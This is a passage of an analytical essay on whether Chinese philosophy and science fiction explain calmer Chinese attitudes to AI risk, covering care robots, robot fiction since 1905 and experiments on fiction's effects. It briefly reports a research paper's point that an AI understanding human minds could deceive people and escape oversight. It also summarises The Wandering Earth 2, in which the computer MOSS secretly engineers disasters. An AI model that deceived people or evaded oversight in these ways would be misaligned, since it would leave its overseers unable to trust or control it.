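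That suggestion makes more sense alongside the *Principles on Symbiosis for Natural Life and Living AI* (2023), which Zeng drafted with Enmeng Lu and Kang Sun. They expect that humans will probably lose their place at the top of the "intelligence pyramid". They argue that a superior intelligence is less likely to live in harmony with humans if humans cannot live in harmony with the other creatures on Earth. They say people should respect such an intelligence's existence unless it poses an extreme risk to human survival.

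Song and Zeng thus start from the same belief, that humans are not supreme, and draw different conclusions from it. For Song, the belief makes a superior being less shocking. For Zeng, it raises the question of how a superior being will treat its inferiors, and human behaviour towards animals is a discouraging precedent. (Zeng assumes here that a superintelligence would take an interest in the human example, which it might not.)

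Zeng's hopes depend heavily on empathy. Zeng, Lu and Sun thought that superintelligence would probably surpass people in empathy and altruism, since it would surpass them in every mental ability. But a con artist can understand other people very well without caring about them. Zeng, Feifei Zhao and colleagues (2025) acknowledged in *Super Co-alignment of Human and AI for Sustainable Symbiotic Society* that an AI that understood people's beliefs and desires could use that understanding to deceive them and escape oversight. They still want humans and AI to shape shared values together, but with outside supervision and humans making the final decisions.

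Zeng and colleagues draw on Wang Yangming, a Confucian philosopher of the Ming dynasty, in their technical research. Wang taught that the mind in itself has neither good nor evil, and that both appear when intentions form. Zeng and colleagues argue that AI likewise has neither before training and acquires both from human data. They conclude that correcting an AI's answers is not enough, because telling good from evil requires real understanding, which in turn requires a sense of self. Zhao and Zeng's group both know Chinese philosophy thoroughly, but Zhao thinks the danger begins when a machine becomes self-conscious, while Zeng's group considers self-consciousness a precondition of safety.

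Zeng and Zhao are also hard to dismiss as outsiders to the debate Song describes. The Berggruen Institute's announcement of *Intelligence and Wisdom*, Song's 2020 edited book on AI and related technologies by 17 Chinese thinkers, lists both as contributors. They are only two of the 17, though, and no one has published a survey of what Chinese philosophers in general think about superintelligence.

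### Confucians and care robots

Confucian scholars are the most alarmed group in Song's own account, mainly because of care robots. *Digital Confucius and Virtuous AI* (Seok 2024) describes several such critics. Sor-Hoon Tan objects that AI replaces interaction between people with interaction between people and machines. Others doubt that a robot could ever relate to an old person as a son or daughter does.

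These critics are alarmed about loneliness and neglected duties, which does not contradict Song's claim that there is less panic about existential risk. But a Confucian who believes that children owe their parents personal care has an obvious reason to dislike a machine that does the caring. This is better evidence that a tradition shapes attitudes to AI than most of the arguments about immortals and creation stories, and in this case Confucianism makes people more worried.

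Confucians disagree about this too. Seok also reports Kim and Strudler's view that people should give robots roles and duties as members of a team, rather than rights that set them against humans. Seok thinks engineers could train AI systems for such roles, though giving them perfect Confucian virtue would be very hard.

Other philosophers use tradition to argue for restraint. In *The "Possibility" and "Oughtness" of AI Development*, Wang and Zhang appeal to the old principle that the *dao* should govern technique, and conclude that people should not build everything they can. They also count "putting people first" among China's traditional principles, which is in tension with the claim that Chinese tradition gives humans no special place.

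Han Shuifa of Peking University is more optimistic, but for a reason that has little to do with humility. In *人工智能时代的人文主义* ("Humanism in the age of artificial intelligence"), Han (2019) accepts that superintelligence might dominate, enslave or even eliminate humanity, but remains hopeful, arguing that people improve their own minds as they improve their machines and can consciously direct their own evolution. Han also describes the prevailing opinion about AI's future as helpless and defeatist. This may refer to other intellectuals, but one would not expect such a description from a philosopher in Beijing if Chinese traditions had made society calm about AI.

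### One tradition, opposite outcomes

Many people have blamed Daoism and Confucianism for holding back Chinese technology by teaching that man-made things disturb the natural order and should be rejected. Zhang disputes this. Other writers now credit the same traditions with China's welcome for AI. Both groups can find supporting quotations, because the texts are old, numerous and full of disagreement.

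Chinese tradition could be used to explain alarm about AI as easily as calm, so the calm found in polls is no evidence that the tradition caused it. If polls had found people in China more frightened of AI than Americans, an essayist could have cited the gardener who refused to use a well-sweep, Confucian fears for the family, and a Daoist warning against interfering with nature. The essayist might have added that Americans expect to remain in charge of their machines because they were raised on a story in which God gives humans dominion over the Earth.

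A defender could answer that the same trait can have opposite effects in different conditions. Respect for the natural order might have discouraged inventors in a farming society, yet might reassure people in a city where technology is already part of the surroundings. That is possible, but then the change in conditions would explain the change in attitude. The defender would also have to specify in advance which conditions turn distrust into welcome.

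### Can a tradition shape feelings without settling arguments?

The best reply is that philosophers' views are a poor guide to how most people feel. Philosophers follow arguments, which can lead them far from the feelings they grew up with. Most people never examine those feelings, so the proverbs and family stories they absorbed could make a superhuman machine feel less threatening, even if Zhao and Zeng had the better arguments. Zhang's history is compatible with this reply because it concerns invention rather than emotion.

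The reply saves the explanation, but if philosophers' conclusions are no guide to popular feeling, then the calm of some philosophers is not evidence for the explanation either.

A survey could test the idea by looking for a pattern that other explanations do not predict. If the idea is right, people in China with strongly Confucian views of family duty should worry more than other people there about robots that care for the elderly, but less about superintelligence. Faith in technology or trust in the government would probably make people calmer about both. The questions would need to cover specific beliefs, since few people in China call themselves Confucians.

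An experiment could separate the influence of a tradition from the skill of whoever quotes it. Researchers would randomly assign Chinese readers to a passage about kindly immortals, the story of the gardener, or an unrelated text, then ask them all about losing control of AI. If the immortals passage calmed readers and the gardener story had little effect, that would support defenders of the cultural explanation. If the first calmed readers and the second worried them, that would suggest writers can use the tradition to support either attitude.

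## Does Chinese science fiction lack stories of machines turning on people?

Chinese science fiction has stories of machines that turn on people. In one story from around 1980, robots riot, and the hidden villain of *The Wandering Earth 2*, one of the most popular Chinese films of 2023, is a computer that engineers disasters for decades. Such stories may be rarer in China than in the United States, as some specialists think, but nobody seems to have counted them. In the 1960s, robots in Chinese science fiction were nearly always helpful, probably more because of politics than tradition.

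### Who makes the claim

Selina Xu makes the strongest version of the claim in The Ideas Letter, calling Chinese science fiction "utterly unlike" the American kind and tracing the Western fascination with thinking machines from *The Terminator* back to Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* (1818) and Samuel Butler's *Erewhon* (1872). Virginia Conn, who studies Chinese science fiction at the Stevens Institute of Technology, is more cautious, telling the magazine Domino Theory that robot uprisings are common in American science fiction and appear much less often in Chinese contexts.

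Conn and Nathaniel Isaacson, another specialist, think the history of slavery makes Americans nervous about handing housework to others, even to a robot. In China, Isaacson adds, people expected the socialist state to free them from housework so that they could take jobs. Yao Zhongqiu instead traces the fear of machines to the biblical creation story. The slavery explanation is also incomplete, because it doesn't account for *R.U.R.*, the 1920 play by the Czech writer Karel Čapek that introduced the word "robot" and in which artificial workers exterminate nearly all of humanity.

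Wendi Yan's remark that she grew up in China without a golem is about childhood myths rather than science fiction. It is also one person's memory, and many Americans grew up without golem stories too. The golem doesn't always rebel, either. In a version from 1674, a Polish rabbi makes a clay man to do the housework. It never disobeys, but it grows a little every day until he can hardly reach the charm that keeps it alive. He waits until it is too big to disable safely, and when he does disable it, the clay falls on him and kills him.

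### A flirtatious automaton and some polite servants

The nearest ancient Chinese counterpart is in the *Liezi*, a Daoist text traditionally attributed to a philosopher of the fifth century BC, though many scholars date the present version about eight hundred years later. A craftsman named Yan Shi brings a king a humanlike figure that sings and dances, then flirts with the king's concubines. Bourne writes in *The Ancient Imagination Behind China’s AI Ambition* that the king, angry and afraid, ordered the figure destroyed. But in the *Liezi* itself, the king wants to execute Yan Shi, who hurriedly takes the figure apart to prove that it is only leather, wood, glue and paint. The king examines the pieces, is delighted, and wonders aloud whether human skill can equal nature's.

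The automaton does something its maker did not intend, and the king, out of jealousy, nearly has the maker killed. But the king ends up admiring the machine, and the story is neither a warning about machines nor an endorsement of them.

Machines in later tales behave better. Zhang Zhuo, a scholar who died around 730, wrote of a polite robot that poured wine for party guests and a robot monk that begged for alms and bowed to anyone who gave. A collection published in 978 includes a mechanical maid. Bourne attributes such tales to the needs of a farming society, where more workers meant more wealth. The ancient Greeks wished for such servants too. In the *Iliad*, golden maids help the god Hephaestus, so obedient servants in old stories can't explain why people in China and the West feel differently about AI today.

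### From national dreams to robot doctors

Liang Qichao's 1902 novel, often treated as the starting point of Chinese science fiction, has no thinking machines. It is a political novel in which a descendant of Confucius lectures to a huge crowd, including foreigners, on how democracy made China a superpower. (Xu places the lecture in 2062 and Bourne in 1962, because Liang's Western date does not match his count of years from the birth of Confucius.) The novel is good evidence that Chinese writers linked technology with national revival, but not of what they thought about intelligent machines.

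*Integrating Humans with Machines*, Ruiying Zhang's study of robots in early Chinese science fiction, describes a less cheerful story about invention, written by Xu Nianci in 1905. A man discovers how to generate electricity with the brain and opens a school in Shanghai to teach the skill. His pupils no longer need lamps, telegraphs or coal. Many people lose their jobs, and the inventor has to flee to his home town.

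By the 1960s most of the machines in Chinese science fiction were friendly. In Xiao Jianheng's "A Strange Robot Dog", from a 1963 collection by a children's publisher, a boy receives a mechanical dog that learns from experience and leads lost children home. The boy wonders whether it is a real dog. His uncle, a biophysicist, tells him that "machines are still machines" and cannot match the bodies of humans and animals.

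Liu Xingshi's "The Rural Doctor", also from 1963, is about a robot that treats the members of a farming commune. It makes mistakes in difficult cases, so its makers attach a television that lets human doctors help with the diagnosis. The villagers grow so fond of the machine that the narrator doubts they would exchange it for a living doctor. Ruiying Zhang notices that the people who correct the machine's mistakes have become its technical support, though no one in the story minds.

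The best-known robot of the period is Iron Egg, in Ye Yonglie's *Little Smarty Travels to the Future* (1978). It does all the household chores, which leaves the wife and mother free to work as a researcher.

### Why the robots of the 1960s did not rebel

In December 1963 Mao Zedong wrote notes on a report about Soviet debates over whether machines could think. He called people who wanted more research on the symbiosis of humans and machines "reconciliationists", and described those who thought only humans could do creative work as "prudent". Chinese writers on the subject gave a Marxist reason for the second view. They argued that thought grows out of labour and the social relations that labour creates, so a computer, which has no part in these, cannot think. On this account, a computer also cannot decide to rebel.

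Earlier that year, however, the Chinese magazine *Science Pictorial* had serialised "Siema", a story by the Soviet writer Anatoly Dneprov. In it, a scientist builds a robot that teaches itself, becomes conscious, and tries to cut its maker open alive to learn more about the nervous system. In 1966, at the start of the Cultural Revolution, the magazine denounced itself for printing the story and called the idea that machines would dominate humans "reactionary" and "anti-scientific".

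Ruiying Zhang concludes that the critics were defending a doctrine about what thought is, and were not afraid of intelligent machines. But an editor who had read the denunciation would still have been foolish to print a Chinese "Siema", however well it suited readers. The helpful robots in stories from these years are therefore weak evidence of what people would have written if left alone.

The doctrine may have had some influence on attitudes to AI. Fang Shimin dismissed superintelligence on similar grounds, and many of the students in Corvino and Li's survey doubted that AI would surpass people. Part of the calm could come from Marxist schooling rather than from Laozi, but no one has tested this, and many Americans who have never read Marx also doubt that machines can think.

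### Riots, divorces and a political campaign

Robots in Chinese science fiction became less obedient after Mao's death. The science fiction writer and scholar Wu Yan surveyed stories from 1978 to 1983 at an online seminar in November 2020. According to the seminar announcement, the Berggruen Institute's *AI Narratives in Contemporary Chinese Science Fiction* (2020), the number of robot stories "ballooned" in 1979, and by 1980 writers had begun to ask what artificial intelligence is. In *Riot on the Ziwei Island That Shocked the World*, intelligent robots break the law and riot together. In other stories from those years, robots play competitive ball games or settle into human households.

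The Berggruen Institute's report on the seminar, *AI Narratives in Contemporary Chinese Science Fictions*, also describes a change in public attitudes. People who had thought of robots as servants began to worry about the moral codes governing them, and later generations worried about AI that hides its intentions or rebels.

In some stories from these years, machines cause trouble by obeying too well. In Wei Yahua's "I Decided to Divorce My Robot Wife", parents have favoured sons for so long that there are not enough women, so men marry robots. The narrator leaves his because she is too perfect and too obedient. Hua Li, a scholar of Chinese literature at Montana State University, reads the story as an attack on the preference for sons and on the patriarchal ideal of a wife, but she also finds some unease about machines in the family. In the 1986 film *Dislocation*, a weary official builds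 a robot double to attend meetings and banquets for him. Isaacson calls the double "a very socialist robot", though it later develops a will of its own.

For decades, Chinese publishers had classed science fiction as children's literature or popular science, and authors who were expected to make children love science had little reason to write about murderous robots. In October 1983, conservatives in the Communist Party began a campaign against "spiritual pollution", a vague term for unwelcome Western influences. It lasted only a few months, but critics used it to attack science fiction writers, including Ye Yonglie. Ferrario, in *Beijing's new passion for science fiction*, writes that the Party kept the genre out of bookshops and cinemas until the late 1980s, which can't be quite right if *Dislocation* came out in 1986. Still, the campaign came just as Chinese authors had started to write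 about rebellious machines.

The state now promotes the genre. In 2026 the state magazine Beijing Review published Zhang Yage's *Sci-fi, from literary niche to soft power dynamo*, which celebrated the genre's rise. According to Ferrario, the industry took in 126 billion yuan (about $18 billion) in 2025. Publishers still need official approval for what they print, and Li thinks events such as the robot dance at the 2025 New Year television gala encourage authors to write positively about robots, in line with government policy. But the state does allow stories about murderous computers, and the state-owned China Film helped to produce one, *The Wandering Earth 2*.

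### MOSS

In the first film, *The Wandering Earth* (2019), people have fitted the planet with thousands of engines to escape a dying sun. When Jupiter's gravity catches the Earth, MOSS, the computer that runs the accompanying space station, calculates that the planet is lost and prepares, with the world government's permission, to save the station instead. The novelist Fei Dao used the scene at the Berggruen Institute's seminar to illustrate how hard it is to teach values to a machine, because MOSS's plan is rational by its own calculation but monstrous to the people it would leave behind.

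*The Wandering Earth 2*, which opened on 22 January 2023, is a prequel to *The Wandering Earth*. Sino-Cinema's *The Wandering Earth II (2023)* describes how, in 2044, someone hacks the controls of a space station and a swarm of drones, and the station crashes onto a research base and kills thousands. Suspicion falls on supporters of a rival plan to preserve humanity as digital minds.

By 2058 a quantum computer called 550W is running the engine project and interviewing astronauts. According to IMDb, it advises a pilot, Liu Peiqiang, to hand over custody of his son because his wife will die within 84 days. A programmer, Tu Hengyu, watches the pilot's outburst and thinks of his daughter, who died in a car crash. He breaks the law by uploading her recorded mind to 550W. Immediately afterwards the engines on the Moon explode, and the Moon begins to fall towards the Earth.

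The explanation comes in a scene during the credits. The computer, which has renamed itself MOSS (roughly "550W" upside down), tells a digital copy of Tu that it is behind the disasters, including some still to come. It has also concluded that the best way to preserve human civilisation is to destroy humanity. Bright Lights Film Journal's *The Ignition of Species Being* offers a gentler interpretation, in which MOSS has learned that people stop fighting one another only when they face an outside threat, so it creates threats. Even in that reading, people have lost control of the system steering their planet, and hardly any of them know it.

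Xu cites *The Wandering Earth* as a story of science and collective effort overcoming extinction, and does not mention MOSS. That fairly describes most of the film, in which engineers and pilots from many countries save the Earth. Sino-Cinema's reviewer thought the theme of AI taking over human life was underdeveloped, and a viewer who left before the end of the credits could miss the worst of it. But a film can have a murderous computer and still celebrate the brave people who keep humanity alive, as *The Terminator* and its sequels do.

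The film earned 4.02 billion yuan and was the second most successful of the 2023 New Year season. One of China's biggest hits is therefore a counterexample to the claim that its popular culture has no machine that turns on people.

### Merged, uploaded or replaced

In Jiang Bo's *The Gate of Machines*, machines displace people more quietly. *From fiction to reality* (Zhang Yage, 2026), another article in Beijing Review, calls it a "darker path", on which people and machines merge until the line between them blurs. The article dates the work to around 2023, but it must be older, since a story of nearly the same title, "Gate of the Machines", is in the 2020 anthology *Artificial Gods*.

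In such a future, humanity gradually stops being a separate thing, so nobody has to attack it. Whether that counts as a catastrophe depends on the reader. The Daoist alchemists Gai Fei discusses, who hoped for a metallic body, might have welcomed it.

Liu Cixin, whose fiction the *Wandering Earth* films draw on, imagined a digital uprising much earlier. In *China 2185*, a novel finished in 1989 and never formally published, an engineer scans the brains of six dead people, including Mao, into a computer. The minds get into the national network, where copies of one of them set up their own republic and threaten the living. These are digital humans rather than AI in the usual sense, but the government responds by shutting down the network, the same simple remedy of pulling the plug that appears in Lily Kuo's report from Beijing.

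### What recent writers do with AI

Wu Yan says AI stories have grown in number and variety since 1984, and now often deal with competition between humans and the species that succeed them. The critic Feng Zhang, who writes as Sanfeng, surveyed the more recent stories at the same seminar. Sanfeng found that earlier AI fiction resembled distant fables about robots, while younger authors know how machine learning works and prefer emotional and moral conflicts caused by AI that people already live with. Sanfeng thought the influence of the British series *Black Mirror*, whose episodes usually end badly, was hard to exaggerate. Sanfeng's example of a hopeful future in which humans and AI live together was a Japanese novel, Hiroshi Yamamoto's *The Stories of Ibis*.

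The novelists at the seminar did not sound especially calm. Baoshu found strong AI "other-worldly and dreadful" to write about, but doubted that current methods would produce it. Fei Dao thought humans and AI might develop values so different that they could hardly trust each other. Yet Fei Dao's fiction can be gentle. In Fei Dao and Ash (2025), *The Storytelling Robot*, the translator of one story admired its fairy-tale feel, quiet humour and deep melancholy.

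Chen Qiufan is harder to classify. Zhao Yao, in *Scientific Reflection and Soul Saving in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that Chen's collection *Algorithms for Life* is less about the threat of AI than about where people should go once they live under its influence. Feng, in *Beyond poetic nostalgia*, treats Chen as a critic of technological society, along with Han Song, whose novel *Subway* is about a train lost in endless tunnels. Conn thinks that books like *AI 2041*, which Chen wrote with the investor Kai-Fu Lee, make new products seem normal and inevitable even when the stories criticise them. Lee has invested in some of the technologies involved. Its story "Quantum Genocide" is nonetheless about a scientist who uses autonomous drones for mass killing. That would be an AI catastrophe in which the person giving the orders stays in control.

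*Artificial Gods* contains fourteen stories by twelve Chinese writers. According to Shine's *Science fiction writers imagine an AI future*, all of them deal with worries about a future with AI, which may be "a powerful destroyer or an innocent creature". The collection's editor, Liu Weijia, recalled that many people had considered the threat of AI groundless until the program AlphaGo beat leading players of the board game Go in 2016. Chinese science fiction still has friendly machines too. The hero of *Living With Robots*, which won China's Nebula Award for science fiction in 2023, is a clumsy, harmless robot. A 24-year-old reader told Beijing Review that many robots in science fiction are saviours or destroyers of civilisation, but did not say how many of those stories were Chinese.

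### Huang's objection

Xiuqi Huang thinks the contrast between Chinese and Western science fiction is misleading. Huang's doctoral thesis at the University of Edinburgh, *Nonhuman Sentience and the SF Other* (2024), examines what editors and authors call "Chinese-style science fiction" in the American magazine *Clarkesworld* and on the Chinese platform *Non-Exist*. The label rests on the assumption that Western science fiction is the normal kind, so a story has to look exotic to count as Chinese, usually by including elements of traditional culture. Chinese authors who accept this end up describing themselves as foreigners would. Huang calls this self-Orientalism, after Edward Said's term for treating "the East" as a timeless opposite of the West. English-speaking authors on the Chinese platform can also write in this style, which suggests that it depends little on growing up in China.

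This contrast between Chinese and Western science fiction hides the variety of Chinese writing and reduces two centuries of Western fiction to *Frankenstein* and *The Terminator*. Huang's comparison of Isaac Asimov and Hao Jingfang is a good corrective. Asimov, an American, disliked stories in which robots destroy their makers, and his robots become more human and more sympathetic as they develop. Hao's AI has no body or emotions and pursues non-human goals. Someone who read only these two authors would conclude that Americans, rather than the Chinese, trust machines.

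Huang compares a few authors closely, so the thesis can't establish what is typical of either country, and neither can Xu's examples. Several of the novelists at the seminar were also wary of the contrast. Xia Jia denied that there is any essential "Chineseness", and put the differences down to China's experience of modernisation. Chen said that a whole generation of Chinese writers had begun by imitating Western ones.

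A story that a Chinese author has written, a Chinese studio has filmed and a Chinese audience has paid to see is part of Chinese culture, even if the idea came from abroad. A defender of the cultural explanation could still argue from Chen's remark that if Chinese authors took the hostile machine from foreign books, their own tradition might not have produced it. That may be so, but Chinese authors also took science fiction itself from abroad, including the optimistic kind.

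### Absent, rarer or different?

Chinese science fiction does have stories of machines turning on people, though they are plausibly rarer, and very likely were in the 1960s. For recent decades, the evidence that they are rarer is mainly the impressions of specialists such as Conn, who have read far more of the genre than most people who write about AI. Wu Yan and Sanfeng expanded their surveys into chapters of *Imagining AI* (2023), a collection on how different cultures picture intelligent machines, but these are short histories of notable works, and the summary of Wu's talk gives no figure more precise than "ballooned".

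The machines in these Chinese examples are mostly cold or over-obedient rather than vengeful. But the examples are a handful out of thousands of stories, too few to show that Chinese science fiction is different. Cold machines also appear in stories from elsewhere, such as the British-American film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, in which the computer HAL calmly kills all but one of the ship's crew.

Counting the stories would be tedious but not difficult. Researchers could take every story from a large Chinese magazine and an American one over the same twenty years, and record whether a machine harms people, whether it does so out of malice, obedience or indifference, and who wins. They would have to count popular films separately and weight them by audience, because a film like *Wandering Earth 2* reaches more people than a year of short stories. They should also include foreign films that Chinese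 audiences watch, since a Chinese child can learn to fear killer robots from *The Terminator* as easily as an American child can.

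## Can stories explain how much people fear AI?

Stories clearly affect how people picture an AI catastrophe, but there is much less evidence that they make people expect one. Chinese audiences also watch American films about hostile AI. *Terminator Genisys* (2015), in which a machine sets out to exterminate humanity, earned more in China than in the United States. If people in both countries know the same stories about killer robots, a shortage of Chinese-made stories cannot explain much of a difference in fear.

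### How a story might frighten people

The explanation depends on four steps:

1. Films and novels give people vivid scenarios in which AI turns on humanity.
2. People judge an event more likely when they can easily picture it.
3. People who think a catastrophe likely worry more, support tighter limits on AI, and in some cases make a career of preventing it.
4. People in China have met fewer such stories than Americans have, so they are calmer.

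Psychologists have good evidence for the second step in general, and call it the availability heuristic. For example, people overestimate deaths from tornadoes, which make the news, and underestimate deaths from asthma, which rarely do. But tornadoes are real, and people may respond differently to events they know are invented.

Some experts on military technology take seriously the idea that stories shape how much people fear AI. ICDS (2018), an Estonian defence research centre, quotes the American analyst Paul Scharre, who wondered how the debate on autonomous weapons would have gone if James Cameron had never made the *Terminator* films. Without such visions, he asked, "would we fear autonomous lethal machines?"

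### What students in Budapest imagined

In *Envisioning AI futures*, Vicsek and Pinter (2026) studied the difference between imagining a disaster and expecting one. They interviewed 60 Budapest students from outside science and engineering, half in 2021–22 and half in 2024–25. They asked the students to imagine a very good and a very bad future with AI, however unlikely, and separately asked them what they expected to happen.

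Fifty of the 60 people brought up science fiction without prompting. Many thought of *The Terminator* first, and some knew its plot only from jokes and conversation. The bad futures they described involved uprisings and machine dictators, while the good ones were mostly vague or consisted of robots doing the housework.

Yet few of the students expected the disasters they described. They typically thought the films exaggerated a real problem, or put the worst outcomes 100 to 200 years away. Only two found science fiction highly realistic. A few had become more favourable to AI because the films seemed to portray it so unfairly.

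These interviews support the first step and cast doubt on the second. They can't measure how much the films changed anyone's mind, since there was no comparison group that had grown up without them, and people are poor judges of their own influences. (Of the eight students who said science fiction had not influenced them, seven mentioned it anyway.)

The students interviewed after ChatGPT's release relied less on films and more on their own use of AI, and they talked more about misinformation and jobs. In the Melbourne survey, a large majority of the employees in China used AI regularly at work. If the same shift is happening there, old stories may matter less each year.

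### Experiments with films and stories

The political scientists Charli Carpenter and Kevin Young described in Good Authority a survey experiment they ran on autonomous weapons. They asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans which science fiction films and series they had seen from a list. Half answered before giving their views on the weapons, and half afterwards. Carpenter and Young also tested whether calling the weapons "killer robots" made people more hostile to them.

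Neither the label nor the reminder of science fiction had a significant effect on the sample as a whole. People who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to the weapons, especially if the film questions came first, but this was true only of the most devoted fans. When respondents explained their fears in their own words, few mentioned science fiction.

Defenders of the explanation can fairly object that the experiment tested the effect of a reminder. Someone who has known about the Terminator since childhood may not need reminding, so the reminder could fail even if the films had shaped that person's views years earlier. The fans' opposition isn't conclusive either, because people who already worry about machines may seek out films about them. Autonomous weapons also differ from loss of control, since a commander can give a weapon its targets and still be able to call it back.

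Other research does not simply show that fiction spreads fear. Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues (2022) used a national American survey to test whether science fiction, news and conversation affect views of AI, separately or together (*Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence*). They did not find that people who watch more science fiction are generally more opposed to AI.

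Films can also make people friendlier to machines. In *Meaning Through Fiction*, Appel, Krause and colleagues showed some participants a full-length film with a humanoid robot in a main role and others a control film. The robot film indirectly made people more willing to buy or use such robots, and the effect was still present two weeks later. The researchers argue that fiction can give meaning to technologies that would otherwise be disconcerting.

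Fiction can change political attitudes too. *It's the End of the World and They Know It* (2018) reports three experiments in which dystopian stories made people more willing to justify radical political action, especially violence, but did not reduce their trust in politics. A critic who knew only the plots would probably have predicted a loss of trust as well. It is therefore risky to infer from the plot of *The Wandering Earth* or *The Terminator* how the film affects its audience.

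The research with Chinese participants concerns how strongly people identify with humanity as a whole, rather than how much they fear AI. PsyPost's *Science fiction may help foster a sense of global solidarity* describes experiments in which short written science fiction stories strengthened this identification, apparently by evoking awe. This gives some support to the view that Chinese science fiction is a source of collective hope. But it does not follow that such readers will be calmer about extinction, since people who care more about humanity have more to lose if it dies out.

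### How strong the effect would have to be

None of these experiments measured how much Chinese participants fear an AI catastrophe, but we can calculate how strong the effect of stories would have to be to explain a gap in worry between two countries. Suppose that each person either has absorbed stories of murderous machines or hasn't. The gap the stories produce is then the difference between the countries in the share of people who have absorbed them, multiplied by the stories' average effect on those people's worry.

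The student surveys gave some reason to think that the share of educated young people who were worried was about 20 percentage points lower in China than in the United States in 2024. If 90% of the Americans and 50% of the Chinese had absorbed such stories (both figures are invented), exposure would have to raise the share of worried people by 50 points to produce that gap, an enormous effect for entertainment. If the Chinese figure were 75%, the effect would have to be 133 points, which is impossible because a share cannot rise by more than 100.

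Watching a hundred films may affect people more than watching one. But the more similar the two audiences' exposure to such stories is, the less the stories can explain the difference in how much they fear AI.

### Killer robots at the Chinese box office

*Terminator Genisys* opened in China in late August 2015, nearly two months after its American release. By 30 August it had taken $82.8 million there in about a week, compared with $89.5 million in North America (Collinson, 2015, *Terminator Genisys crosses $400 million worldwide*). It finished with about $113 million in China. In the film, people everywhere are eager to install a new operating system, which turns out to be the AI that will destroy them.

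Part of this success was luck. Every year the Chinese authorities hold back big foreign films for a while to help domestic ones. In *Terminator Genisys Is On Fire In China, Posting Crazy Box Office Numbers*, CinemaBlend thought the delay had helped, and also credited the appeal of the series and its star, Arnold Schwarzenegger. This was the fifth film in the series, so the series' appeal suggests that many Chinese viewers already knew the earlier ones.

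China also has nearly four times as many people as the United States and Canada, so the film earned about a third as much per person in China. Cheaper tickets in China would make the gap in attendance smaller than the gap in earnings. Box-office figures also leave out people who first encountered the Terminator on disc, on television or in a joke. The figures can show that a very large number of people in China are familiar with killer robots, but not that the average Chinese villager has seen as many of them as the average American.

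Hollywood's AI characters are familiar to Chinese intellectuals. In *阐释的偏差* ("The deviation of interpretation"), Xu Yingjin (2022), a philosopher at Fudan University, examines how science fiction films misrepresent AI. Nearly all of Xu's examples are American, including the Red Queen of *Resident Evil*, who kills crowds of innocent people for her company, and VIKI of *I, Robot*, who decides to sacrifice some humans to protect the rest. Xu thinks such films have distorted the public's understanding of AI, causing both needless hopes and "unnecessary panic".

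Xu cites no survey showing that anyone panicked, but the complaint would make little sense if Chinese audiences had not encountered stories about murderous machines. Xu is calm about AI because of a low opinion of the technology, part of which soon became outdated. Xu thought existing methods could hardly produce a conversationalist as fluent as the one in the film *Her*, but ChatGPT appeared about three months later.

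### Someone else's future

A defender can reply that Chinese viewers watch these films as spectacle. The heroes are American and the ruined city is usually Los Angeles, so a viewer in Chengdu might enjoy the explosions without thinking the story has anything to do with China. A Chinese film with a Chinese victim might feel more like a warning.

Hungary is a useful test of this reply. Its popular culture also depends heavily on imported science fiction. Vicsek and Pinter heard students mention no specifically Hungarian works, but the students still used American films to imagine their own future. Hungary is culturally closer to the United States than China is, but it shows that people can think in terms of robot uprising stories that come from another country.

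There are signs of the same thing in China. Writing on the website of the Party's theory journal, Zhong Yan used *The Terminator* as one example to explain loss of control over AI. The writer evidently expected readers to know the film and see how it applied to them.

The Hungarian students also distanced themselves from the films, by treating the disasters as exaggerated or centuries away, so this habit is not unique to China. It may be stronger there, though nobody seems to have compared the two audiences. If it is, something other than the films must lead Chinese viewers to take the same story less seriously, perhaps trust in the state or doubt that machines can think. That factor would then explain their calm.

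### What engineers read when they were young

A better reply is that stories matter most for the small number of people who build AI or warn about it. An American engineer may have read Asimov at twelve, argued about robot ethics at university and then helped start an AI safety organisation. Such people write essays and sign open letters, and the public hears about the danger from them. A long literary tradition could then produce more alarm in one country than another even if people in both had seen the same films.

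There is some support for the idea that stories shape attitudes to AI. Walton, in *Machine Learning in Contemporary Science Fiction*, argues that the technology industry has been "devouring" science fiction, which has informed both the fear of AI catastrophe and the wish to speed AI up. Xu points out that AI scientists were once ordinary members of the public, and that popular images of thinking machines helped to interest them in the field. For *Rethinking the Political Science Fiction Nexus*, Carpenter interviewed leading figures in the movement to ban autonomous weapons and attended its events to study how fiction enters policy-making.

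However, if the same books inspire both people who fear AI and people who rush to build it, having read them does not predict which group a person will join. Chinese readers also had access to foreign science fiction. At the Berggruen Institute's seminar, the novelist Fei Dao said that China's science fiction community started out as readers of a foreign genre in which China hardly appeared, so its members may have read much the same books as their American counterparts.

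Having many robot stories can also make a warning about AI easier to dismiss. Vicsek and Pinter suggest that people may reject a real concern because it sounds like a film plot, much as Fang Shimin blamed the fear of superintelligence on science fiction.

Researchers could test this reply by asking AI engineers in both countries what they read before age eighteen and how likely they think loss of control is. The results would support the reply only if early reading predicted worry within each country and the American engineers had read more of the relevant books. Even then, they would explain the public's attitudes, and not just the engineers', only if engineers' warnings had reached people in one country more than in the other.

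### Do attitudes come before stories?

Attitudes may also shape stories. A studio that thinks audiences are worried about AI has a reason to make a film about it, and people who are already worried have a reason to buy tickets. A country could have few stories about robot uprisings because few people there fear one.

Research suggests that science fiction and identification with humanity can influence each other. In the last of the studies that PsyPost describes, Chinese participants who already identified strongly with humanity sought out more science fiction over the following month, which in turn strengthened that identification. *Can science fiction engagement predict identification with all humanity?*, a survey of Chinese adults, found the same link but cautions that either could cause the other, or that something else could cause both.

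Film scholars often treat stories as evidence of existing attitudes. Mingfen Huang (2024), in *A Multi-dimensional Inspection of Intelligent Robot Narratives in Chinese Science Fiction Movies*, reads changes in Chinese robot films as reflections of changing attitudes to technology. The editor of *Artificial Gods* likewise traced people's worry about AI to AlphaGo's victory, which seems to have changed minds even though decades of films had not.

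Chinese audiences can also influence American films. The World Economic Forum's *Why Hollywood bows to China's movie market* (2015) describes how successes such as *Terminator Genisys* led studios to pay more attention to Chinese viewers, and The Numbers' *International Box Office* (2015) suggested that Chinese ticket sales might save the *Terminator* series. It would be odd to blame Americans' fear of AI on a story that Chinese viewers were helping to keep in production.

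Censorship further complicates the link between stories and fear, because a government can block stories regardless of how people feel. If it also discourages people from voicing their worries, cheerful stories and calm poll answers will appear together even if neither causes the other.

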